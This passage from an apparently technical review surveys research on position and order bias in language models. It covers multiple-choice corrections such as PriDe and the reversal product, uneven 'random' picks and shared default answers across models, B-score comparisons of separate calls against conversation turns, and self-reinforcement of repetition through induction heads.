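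A vote over a fixed set of orders has a flip rate of zero by construction, so the flip rate can't show whether a different set would have produced the same winner. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested whether averaged answers depend on the set of orders, using two very small Qwen3 models. Averaging over four rotations raised accuracy from 49% to 55% for the smaller model and from 67% to 71% for the larger. Averaging over four rotations of the reversed menu gave a different answer from the first average on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Single orders disagreed with each other on 42% and 28%, respectively.

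### What each correction changed

Ok and colleagues applied the corrections to the same questions, except those with only two options. The table shows the typical (geometric mean) change in flip rate and skew. The letter gap is again the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter for the correct answer, in percentage points. "Stably wrong" is the change in the share of questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every rotation.

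| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Letter gap | Accuracy | Stably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 | | |
| PriDe | no change | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The reversal product reduced how often answers depended on the order much more than PriDe did, although the two methods do about equally well on the letter gap. With the reversal product, 15.9% of questions stopped flipping and 0.9% started. With PriDe, 3.5% stopped and 2.7% started, so the total hardly changed. PriDe mainly changed which letters the model chose. On questions that had flipped before, the share of answers on the model's favourite letter fell from 35% to 23%.

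The difference affects model rankings. Without correction, 15.4% of pairs of models swapped places on a benchmark when the option order changed. PriDe left that figure unchanged, while the reversal product cut it to 10.6%.

Combining PriDe with the reversal product works because PriDe can remove the part of a letter preference that mirrored letters share, which the reversal product can't cancel. The reversal product then settles many questions that an average prior doesn't fix. Using the plain average of the letter probabilities as the prior, then applying the reversal product, reduced the letter gap further, to 4.6 points. Applying two prior corrections in a row added little.

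Accuracy rose much less than the share of stably wrong answers did. On about 39% of the questions where the reversal product stopped the answer from flipping, the answer settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other across the orders. The correction removed much of the order effect and exposed the model's mistaken preference for that option's content.

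For the same reason, correcting for order won't necessarily break up a run of identical choices. If a model slightly prefers the river, a successful correction will make it pick the river wherever it appears among the options, and the run may get longer.

### Changing the model itself

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, edited the model's weights rather than its answers. They shuffled the options of 32 questions to get both right and wrong answers to each. For each question they subtracted the model's average internal representation when it was right from the average when it was wrong, and took the mean of these differences as the direction of the bias. They then took the last matrix in the network, which turns the internal representation into token scores, and set to zero the rows that interacted most with that direction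 (32 rows for Llama 3 8B).

Pruning raised Llama 3's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 52.3% to 56.7%. Adding an "I don't know" option instead, and then taking the model's most probable answer among the real options, raised it to 60.7%. Using both methods raised it to 65.3%. Pruning made almost no difference for Mistral 7B.

These gains depend on how the researchers read the answer. The figures above come from the probabilities of the option letters. When Choi and colleagues instead let Llama 3 write a reply and matched its text to the options, the model scored 65.7% without any correction, but the same method lowered Mistral's score by 12 points. Pruning also requires access to the model's weights and some questions with known answers. The edited matrix helps produce every token the model writes, not just its choices among options.

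### When a hosted model returns only text

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so PriDe and the reversal product can't be applied directly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each query and used their frequencies instead, which is expensive. The "I don't know" option can also help with such models, so *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) goes slightly too far in concluding that reordering the options is the only workable remedy. The "I don't know" option raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on the science questions from 65.3% to 71.4%, but made almost no difference on a set of general exam questions.

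Text-only models can also give different answers to identical queries, so a changed answer after reordering may not be an order effect. Ok and colleagues therefore gave three OpenAI models the options in the same order twice, then compared the disagreement between those answers with the disagreement between answers to different orders.

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
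| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers detectably more when the order changed than when the same order was repeated. Its flip rate over four rotations was 34%, and without the repeated queries a tester could easily have attributed all of those flips to order. A tester can apply the same check to the three-path forest menu by running each of the three rotations several times and comparing the disagreement within a rotation with the disagreement between rotations.

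On a fixed budget, running different orders is better than repeating one order. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier comparison at equal cost in which GPT-4 agreed with reference verdicts slightly more often when the order varied (62.5%) than when it stayed the same (60.9%).

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, propose a method that needs only text and an answer key. They send the model thousands of menus without meaningful content to find which lines it favours, then place correct answers more often on the lines it favours least. With n options, a model that chooses purely by position will then be right at most 1/n of the time. But placing answers at random already makes that figure exactly 1/n, and SCOPE can overcorrect by pushing it lower. A model that picks the top line 70% of the time and the other three 10% each would score 13% by position alone instead of 25%.

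Jeong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 common-sense questions five times each. SCOPE raised the number of questions the model got right every time from 337 to 398, but it also raised the number the model got wrong every time from 34 to 59. With majority voting over ten shuffles, the model got almost as many right every time (389) and fewer wrong every time (33).

Telling a model to ignore the order is easy but works poorly. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and should be considered fairly, the standard deviation of its accuracy across letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, an instruction against bias cut the number of questions the model always got right from 337 to 132. Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that telling models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second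 of two options by more than 5 points when the labels were (A) and (B), and had different effects with other labels. Replacing the letters with neutral identifiers such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points, though it often remained noticeable. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

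### Tests of values and preferences

Accuracy can't be used to detect order effects in a test of values, because every option is legitimate. A model that ignores the content would do badly on an exam, but here its answers can pass for moderate views. Didenko and colleagues recommend checking whether each position gets an equal share of the picks when both orders are pooled, and how often swapping the options changes the chosen content. Both checks are needed because a model that favours the first position on some questions and the second on others can still split its picks equally.

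The usual precaution is to show each option as A in half the trials and as B in the other half, then average the results. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows how this average can mislead. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials with each arrangement, so it chose each option 50% of the time, as an undecided model would. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels were swapped, and chose the same value in 93% of its trials.

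Won and colleagues counted how often, across 18 dilemmas, a model's most common answer was the same letter in both arrangements. A model answering at random would do this on about 34% of dilemmas. Opus 4.8 did it on 61% through a subscription command-line program, 39% through the plain developer interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 100% through a restricted client to 22% with reasoning. As fixed letters became rarer, clear choices between values appeared. On a scale from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (always the same value), Opus 4.8 rose from 0.34 through the command-line program to 0.66 through the developer interface, and stayed about there with reasoning.

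The low first score was therefore not evidence of neutral values. Won and colleagues don't treat the later scores as a measure of the model's true values either, because those scores also depend on how the researchers accessed the model.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets a fixed letter more favourably, as a language model's way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. Its evidence is that a mathematical model of preferences fits the choices much better after averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. This is a good reason to average, but a better overall fit doesn't prove that the language model is indifferent in each case. Opus 4.8 made clearer choices on the same dilemmas under other settings, and the paint-colour experiments found preferences at temperature 1 that position had hidden at temperature 0. A fixed letter is better treated as a missing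 measurement until a test with sampling or reasoning also finds no preference.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which the model could answer "unknown". Using one fixed order instead of all three rotations of the options changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and declining to answer depending on the order of the options.

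*CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten answers, each reflecting a different group of cultures, and rotated the answers through all ten positions. The models still favoured the first position. When they picked the Confucian Asian answer, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. Because every group's answer appeared in every position, the comparison between cultures is still reasonably fair, but position may have influenced any single pick.

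*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests pairs more thoroughly, using both orders, four wordings of each question and randomised identifiers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests models as judges of advertising in chatbot replies, separately reports how often swapping the order changes the verdict and which position the judge favours. Of its eight judges, only GPT-5.4 showed no detectable lean in either test condition, and most of the others favoured the version shown second.

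GYROval presented the options in a fixed order. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their 20 models each question 30 times at temperature 0, and the repeats were nearly identical. Where they could identify which option counted towards the score, it came second in 129 of 141 questions, so a model that prefers second options would appear to hold the values being counted. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but no record survives of its size or which models it used. The researchers acknowledge the problem and plan to repeat part of the test in both orders, which for two options only doubles the number of queries.

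## Default choices among equally good options, with and without sight of earlier picks

Averaging over option orders removes much of the effect of letters and positions, but the picks are still rarely spread evenly. Most models have a *default choice*, the option they pick most often when several are equally valid and nothing earlier in the context favours one. A model whose default is the river will usually pick it when it starts the forest story afresh, with no earlier picks to copy. Once its earlier picks are in the context, the model may stay with the default or move away from it, depending largely on what the prompt asks for.

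### Uneven picks from models told to choose at random

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 sets of equivalent options, half as text and half as images, and told the models to pick at random. The researchers ran each question in 50 separate calls at temperature 1, without step-by-step reasoning. Their randomness index divides the entropy of the picks by its maximum, so an even spread scores 1 and the same pick every time scores 0. A model that picked one of four options 70% of the time and the others 10% each would score 0.68.

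On the English text questions, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78, GPT-5.1 scored 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11. A model would score about 0.11 if it picked one of four options 96 or 97% of the time and another the rest of the time. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues call this pattern *stochastic collapse*. Its strength also depends on the language. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.78 to 0.18 when the same questions were in Chinese.

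Uneven picks can create a security risk. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who knew this and attacked server D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the patrol chose evenly.

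Some of these defaults are position effects. When Gu and colleagues listed five game moves in the order left, right, up, down and fire, the most common choice was "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the most common choices became "left" and "right", which were now in the middle.

Models can still favor the first-listed option when they reason step by step before answering. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six recent models, all of which reasoned this way, a game in which they earned twice as much for matching another participant's choice as for failing to match it, so neither action was better. Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 97–99% of theirs. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, so these picks followed position rather than the action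 itself.

### Favourite numbers

A request for a number from 1 to 30 has thirty equally valid answers, so a model's picks are easy to compare with an even spread. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked open models for a random integer and computed the probability of every number directly from their scores, which avoids sampling noise.

Instruction-tuned models, the versions trained to act as assistants, almost never chose the first or last number of the range. They also avoided round numbers. On the range 1–100, multiples of 10 received less than 1% of the probability they would get if every number were equally likely. Most of the models preferred odd numbers on that range, but not consistently on shorter ranges.

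The models usually favoured 3 for the range 1–5 and 7 for the range 1–10. People also favour 7. In human studies that Ansari cites, about 28% of respondents named it when asked for a digit. The models had no common favourite on longer ranges, where no number was the top choice in more than 42% of the tested configurations, although 17 came up often for 1–30.

The decoder adds little to this preference. Discarding the least likely tokens, a common setting, typically moved only 3.5% of the probability. Under greedy decoding, however, tiny rounding differences can change the favourite when two candidates are nearly tied. For this reason, the same models gave different numbers in 8 of 125 cases when Ansari ran them with greedy decoding on two kinds of hardware.

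Editing a model's internals can change its favourite option. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) looked for single neurons that influence the choice. A neuron's *activation* is the number it outputs while the model processes a token. When the prompt asked Qwen3 4B for a number from 1 to 40, setting one neuron's activation to zero raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. Huang and Liu measured this on 16 prompt wordings they hadn't used to find the neuron. Doing the same to any of 100 randomly chosen neurons raised the probability of 17 by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

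A model's default answer can stay the same even when its preferences change. A smaller edit to the same neuron reduced the log-odds of 17 against 15 in all 18 wordings of a request for a number from 1 to 30, by 0.28 on average, but changed the top answer in only one. In that wording, the probability of 17 fell from 60% to 49%, while that of 15 rose from 40% to 51%. In the others, the log-odds between the two numbers were at least 3 in absolute value before the edit, so a shift of this size could not reverse their order.

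The experiment shows that this neuron can steer the choice, but it doesn't explain why the model tends to pick 17 without any edit, and Huang and Liu leave that question open. When they copied the neuron's activation from a prompt with different instructions, this reproduced, on average, very little of the difference between the two prompts' answers.

### Different models with the same default

Numbers have little meaning in these prompts, so a default among them could be a quirk. Puzzles with several correct solutions are closer to the tasks people give assistants. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested four open models on puzzles whose solutions they could list in full. In the simpler kind, five items each take a different place, and statements such as "E1 is not in V2" leave two, four or six valid arrangements. The other kind were logic-grid puzzles with clues removed.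 The prompt said that any valid solution would do, and each model answered each puzzle 32 times in separate calls.

| Puzzle | Share of the most common valid answer | Expected under even sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Placement, two solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
| Placement, six solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| Logic grid, four solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

The expected shares exceed one half, one sixth and one quarter because the most frequent solution in 32 random draws tends to get more than an equal share by chance. A solution counts as a default only if its share is above the expected one, and these were above it by a wide margin.

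When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution, the models found that solution in 95–100% of placement puzzles on average, however rarely they had given it before. The added facts also make the puzzle easier, so this doesn't show that the models had considered those solutions the first time.

Much of the default came from the order of presentation. Hou and Tang predicted the answers with a simple search procedure that starts with the item with the fewest possible places, tries the places in the order the prompt lists them, and reports the first complete solution. On new puzzles, this procedure predicted the three main models' most common answer 63–69% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess. Reversing the order of the places raised the share of answers matching the procedure's new first solution by 42–49 percentage points. The prompt did not list the solutions,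 so an order effect can arise even when the model has to construct the options itself. The procedure describes the answers but may not resemble what the model computes internally.

Three pairs of models shared a default on 63–81% of the placement puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance. If a second model checks the first model's answer and arrives at the same one, the agreement may therefore reflect a similar way of searching, and it is weak evidence that the answer is better than the others.

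Parikh (2026) found the same convergence across a much larger set of models in *The One-Word Census*, which put 96 short requests to 105 models, eight times each. Most requests had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of replies, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of replies were "serendipity".

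Models that didn't give the top answer tended to give the same second one. For condiments, the usual answer was "ketchup", and 91% of the other replies were "mustard". Word frequency doesn't explain the top answer, because it was the category's most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato", for instance, is more common than "carrot" but accounted for 4 of the 828 vegetable replies.

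People agree with each other much less than the models do. In 20 categories that overlap with older surveys of American students, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. The procedures differed, since the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only each student's first. The gap is still large, and it remained when each model was counted only once.

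The census ran until early October 2026 and includes GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. Some newer models are more conventional than older ones, and others are less. Parikh measured, in bits, how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers were half as likely, so a lower score means more conventional answers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24, compared with 2.06 for GPT-3.5. Claude models became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score, 1.00, but Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98.

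A model's fixed default can also be an unusual answer. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs. Reasoning made answers more conventional for 22 of 25 models that let users turn it off, which fits Foster's finding that reasoning doesn't make models choose evenly among options.

### What instruction tuning adds

A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, usually starting with *supervised fine-tuning* on example replies and then rewarding preferred answers. Ansari compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, and the tuned version was further from an even spread in every pair. The table shows five of these pairs for the range 1–30. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even, and its maximum is 0.967.

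| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.06 | 0.52 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.62 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.14 | 0.97 | 5 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.15 | 0.26 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.45 | 0.96 | 17 | 15 |

Tuned Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of more than 99.9%, although its base version had slightly disfavoured that number. Tuning had the opposite effect on Qwen3 1.7B, which almost stopped picking 17 and favoured 15 instead. Tuning also made the models avoid round numbers, which the base models hadn't done, and avoid the first and last numbers more strongly than before.

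The comparison is imperfect because the base models completed a pattern with two solved examples, while the tuned models answered an instruction. The models in all 15 pairs are also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. But Gu and colleagues found a change in the same direction with a different prompt and other models. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, OLMo 3 7B Think put 69% of its probability on 3, while its base version put no more than 14% on any digit.

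When a model picks a word, tuning seems to strengthen a preference that the base model already has. Parikh followed OLMo 3.1 32B through its training stages. The share of its answers that matched the other models' top choice rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 57% by the end of training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer in one word. To separate that effect from a change in preference, Parikh compared the probabilities of the most popular answers in each category. The base model already ranked the top choice first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the top choice's share of the probability among those answers from 44% to 58%.

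Numbers and words may differ here because ordinary text links "tree" to "oak" but gives little reason to prefer one number below 30. If so, tuning concentrates the probability in both cases, but the base model's answers reliably indicate where it will end up only for words. This explanation is inferred from two separate studies that used different models, and "serendipity" fits it badly. The OLMo base model never gave that word in 199 attempts, but supervised fine-tuning made it the top answer at 14%, before later stages cut it to 2%.

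### Thirty separate calls and thirty turns

All of these experiments hid the model's earlier picks from it. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) compared hiding the picks with showing them. They wrote 36 questions on nine topics, such as digits, names, countries and politics. For each topic, one question asked for a random choice, one for a preference, one for an easy fact and one for a hard fact.

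They put each question to eight models in two ways: in 30 separate calls, each with an empty context, and 30 times in one conversation, so the model's previous answers stayed in the context. They shuffled the options in every call and turn, and the model answered with the option itself instead of a letter, so a fixed preference for one position couldn't make one option a favourite. They repeated this ten times per question, at each provider's default temperature.

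The score for an answer *a* is the difference between its shares in the two settings:

B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a).

Suppose a model says 7 in 21 of 30 separate calls and in 3 of 30 turns of a conversation. The B-score of 7 is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. GPT-4o gave similar results when asked for a random digit. A positive score means the model gives an answer less often when it can see its past answers, and a negative score means it gives the answer more often.

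The next table shows GPT-4o's results. Each figure is the average share of the answer that was most common in the separate calls.

| Request | Example | Separate calls | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | "Generate a random digit between 0 and 9." | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Preference | "Which digit between 0 and 9 do you prefer?" | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard fact | "What is the 50th decimal digit of pi?" | 0.68 | 0.39 |
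| Easy fact | "Which digit is the only even prime number?" | close to 1 | close to 1 |

Vo and colleagues report the fall from 0.77 to 0.29 for random questions with four options, where an even choice would give 0.25. If the average also includes the random questions with two and ten options, an even choice would give 0.29. Either way, the bias towards the favourite had almost disappeared. Across all eight models, the favourite's average score was +0.41 on random questions and +0.27 on preference questions.

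A model that chose evenly and ignored its history would still get a small positive score, because chance alone usually makes one option the favourite in 30 calls. With four options, that favourite typically gets about 35% of the picks, which would give a score of about +0.1. The result for random questions is much too large for chance to explain. The result for preference questions also exceeds what chance would produce, but chance accounts for a larger share of it.

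Letting GPT-4o see its earlier picks spread its answers more than raising the temperature did. In separate calls, it picked 7 every time at temperature 0 and still did so about 40% of the time at 1.5. In conversation, at its default temperature of 0.7, it picked each digit about 10% of the time.

The first turn of a conversation is identical to a separate call, however, so someone who asks only once is just as likely to get the default answer, 7. The answers become even only across the whole list of 30, although Vo and colleagues describe the models as removing their own bias.

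### Why a request for randomness leads to switching

With no earlier picks in the context, any digit, including 7, satisfies a request for a random one. After four 7s in a row, another 7 would make the list look less random, so the request becomes a reason to choose a different digit. Vo and colleagues say that the model notices the repetition and corrects it, but their experiment can't show this, because a model that has learned what lists of random digits usually look like would also choose a different digit, without checking its own behaviour.

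Seeing its earlier picks isn't enough to make a model switch, because the wording of the request also matters. In separate calls, GPT-4o favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump both when asked to choose randomly between them and when asked to vote in an imagined election. In a conversation where it could see its earlier picks, its random choices split about evenly, but it still voted for Biden almost every time.

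The eight models date from 2024, but Gu and colleagues found similar switching in a newer one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for digits from 0 to 9 and listed its earlier digits in the prompt, so they didn't test real conversation turns. The digits were close to evenly spread when the prompt listed all the earlier ones, but when it listed only the most recent, they were strongly biased and tended to swing between high and low. A model can even out its totals only if its earlier picks are in the context, so removing them may bring back a bias that the full list had hidden.

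Foster told six models to choose between two options with stated probabilities, which ranged from 1% to 99%. Without a random-number tool, none of them reliably matched those probabilities, even when shown their previous choices.

Even when the totals are balanced, the choices may not be independent. With the complete list, Gu and colleagues found that Gemini still tended to avoid its recent digits for up to ten draws. Suppose a model picks each of two options half the time but switches on 80% of turns, where a fair coin would switch on 50%. An opponent who always bet on a switch would win 80% of the time. Long runs would also be too rare. A fair coin produces twelve identical picks in a row once in 2,048 attempts, and this model would do so about once in 49 million.

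A tester can't collect independent samples in one conversation, because each pick depends on the earlier ones. Separate calls avoid this dependence, but the model then goes back to its default choice, and different models may share that default.

As a model reads, it stores internal information about each token, which later tokens can use through attention. Huang and Liu's experiments suggest that, in the small models they tested, an earlier number affects the next choice mostly through this stored information. They compared prompts that contained an earlier 17 with prompts that contained an earlier 23. Replacing the stored information about that number closed 75–90% of the gap between the two prompts' probabilities for the second digit of the next answer. In a related test, replacing only the activation of a neuron that can change the default choice closed about 0.1% of the gap.

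In the forest story, telling the model to choose a path at random would probably keep it from picking A all twelve times if it could see its earlier picks. If the software cleared the context before every turn, the model could still pick A twelve times despite the same instruction.

### What a score near zero can mean

According to Vo and colleagues, a score near zero can mean that the answer is correct, that the model prefers it, or that the model chooses evenly whether or not it sees its earlier picks. If one answer dominates, the model isn't choosing evenly, so on a question of opinion Vo and colleagues take a near-zero score as a sign of a genuine preference. Their example is GPT-4o's vote for Biden, which had a score of 0.

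A tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers would give the same score. GPT-4o voted for Biden in nearly every separate call, so nearly every conversation also began with a vote for Biden. If the model then repeated its first answer, it would vote for Biden in the remaining 29 turns even without a strong preference.

The average score can be zero even if history determines every pick after the first. Suppose a model chooses the river in 70% of separate calls, and in conversation always repeats its first answer. In 70% of conversations the river gets every pick, for a score of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. In the other 30% it gets none, for a score of +0.7. The average is

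0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

Averaging over conversations would hide the effect of this model's history. The individual conversations' scores would show it, since none of them is near zero. When the first answer is almost always the same, as with the Biden vote, even those scores don't help, and an experimenter would have to use a forced history that starts with the other answer.

A positive score is ambiguous too. On preference questions, the favourite's share fell from 0.89 to 0.68, although nothing in the prompt asked for variety. The model's original preference may have been weak. But a model with a firm preference might also change its answer, because being asked the same question 30 times could suggest that the user wants a different one.

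A visible answer can also make a model repeat itself, so consistency pressure is a realistic alternative. When Hou and Tang left one of OLMo 3.1 32B's earlier puzzle solutions in the conversation and asked again, that solution's share rose by 15 percentage points if it was the model's greedy answer and by 33 points if it was a different valid solution, which the model was less inclined to choose.

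## How repetition in the context makes a choice more likely

A model is usually more likely to give an answer that already appears in its context, unless the prompt calls for variety. Training produces this tendency because ordinary text repeats itself. An article that has mentioned a river five times will probably mention it again, and a model trained to predict text will probably continue a transcript of five A's with another A.

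### How a model copies from its context

Each layer of a language model contains several *attention heads*, which compute their attention weights separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of head that copies, called an *induction head*. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it.

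Suppose the forest transcript records every pick in the form "Choice: A". After the latest menu the text ends with "Choice:", and the model has to supply a letter. Copying the earlier A takes two heads in different layers:

1. A *previous-token head* adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation. The earlier A now carries a trace of the colon before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the final colon with these traces. It finds a match at the earlier A, attends to it and raises A's score.

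*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough, because the earlier A and the final colon share no information until the previous-token head supplies it. Induction heads can also match several recent tokens, which would help distinguish "Choice:" from the other colons in the story.

The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where the model's general knowledge of language doesn't help. The rule doesn't depend on whether the earlier A was a good choice or whether the model made it.

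Models can copy meanings as well as tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words and also supports tasks such as translating a word. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, the models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. If the forest transcript records "Follow the river" instead of "A", copying could favour that option even when it appears under a different letter. This is a prediction, because Feucht and colleagues didn't test menus.

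The evidence for induction heads is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and ran more than 50,000 tests, disabling one head in each. In small models, disabling induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of earlier context. In large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads and the ability to use context appear at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, says that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but follows the same principle. Induction heads are a plausible part of the explanation for a run of identical choices in a current commercial model, but these studies don't establish that the heads cause it.

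### Self-reinforcement

Before instruction-tuned assistants were common, researchers studied repetition mainly as a fault in generated text. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked why models under greedy decoding often repeat one sentence until they reach the length limit, when people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and measured how likely it was to produce each token again.

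A single earlier copy of a sentence made more than 90% of its tokens more likely. The probabilities then rose with almost every added copy until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues called this the *self-reinforcement effect*. It was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability, including those it generates under greedy decoding. If menu choices behave in the same way, a default choice is more likely to come first and also gains more from being repeated.

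In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. With repetition, the probability that the model would write "A" after the next "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The repeated sentence looks much like a run of menu choices, but the context contained no questions, options or other text, so nothing in it favored another letter.

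Yan and colleagues tested how much of the sentence had to stay the same by keeping two of its tokens and replacing the others at random in every copy. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second following the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 after several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models, especially for separated tokens. In the forest story, the menus and narration may change every turn, but "Choice:" and the letter after it stay adjacent, so the format of the log could itself encourage repetition.

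Yan and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model has to learn this pattern to predict such text well.

Newer models still show self-reinforcement. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences, list items, lines of dialogue and pieces of code up to 200 times in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the median probability of continuing the repetition was above 99.8% in ten of the models (log-odds above 6.5). *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect in two models that can listen and speak at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, the more often the model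 said it over the next 20 seconds.

### When solved examples share an answer

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found two related biases in GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. *Majority-label bias* is a tendency to give the answer that appears most often among the solved examples in a prompt. *Recency bias* is a tendency to give the answer that appears near the end. (Where choices earn rewards, researchers call a similar pull towards the most frequent option frequency bias.)

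Zhao and colleagues showed a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews, each labelled Positive or Negative, and asked it to label new ones. Half of the new reviews were positive. With three Positive examples followed by one Negative, the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time, so the last example outweighed the other three. On questions about facts, half of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, though only a quarter should have. It overused the last example's answer by 16 percentage points and the first example's answer by 8.5.

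The researchers also replaced the new review with "N/A", which contains no information about a film. After one Negative and one Positive example, GPT-3 still assigned Positive a 62% probability. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A" raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The method resembles PriDe, except that it estimates the bias of one particular prompt, including its examples.

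When every previous answer is A, A is both the most frequent and the most recent answer, so majority-label bias and recency bias both favour it. The two biases conflict only after a switch. If eleven A's precede one B, majority-label bias still favours A, but recency bias favours B. A model with a recency bias as strong as GPT-3's might then keep choosing B, so a single chance deviation could start a new run.

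Repetition can have a much larger effect when it has no exceptions than when it has just one. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six base models eight short descriptions labelled "cat" or "dog", then asked for the label of a new one. When all eight labels were "cat", no model labelled more than 12% of the dogs correctly. With a balanced set of labels, the models were right 51–86% of the time. Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

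The model may still process the content in such cases. Liu converted the intermediate layers of Llama 3.2 1B into token scores and found that the correct answer was ahead almost every time in the middle layers, even when every example said "cat". The later layers then reversed that lead.

Eight identical labels could also be good evidence about the task. A person who saw them might reasonably conclude that the answer is always "cat". Solved examples differ from a record of past picks because they are meant to show what a right answer looks like. Nobody has told the model in the forest story that its earlier A's were right, but the same copying mechanism could still make it more likely to pick A again.

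It is unclear how much of this carries over to chat assistants. Liu found large effects in instruction-tuned models given plain text: their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced labels. Putting the examples into the chat format cut the difference to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but the benefit depended on the model family. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports less majority-label bias in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. But among Liu's base models, the largest lost the most accuracy. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Liu's main test used examples that all had the same label.

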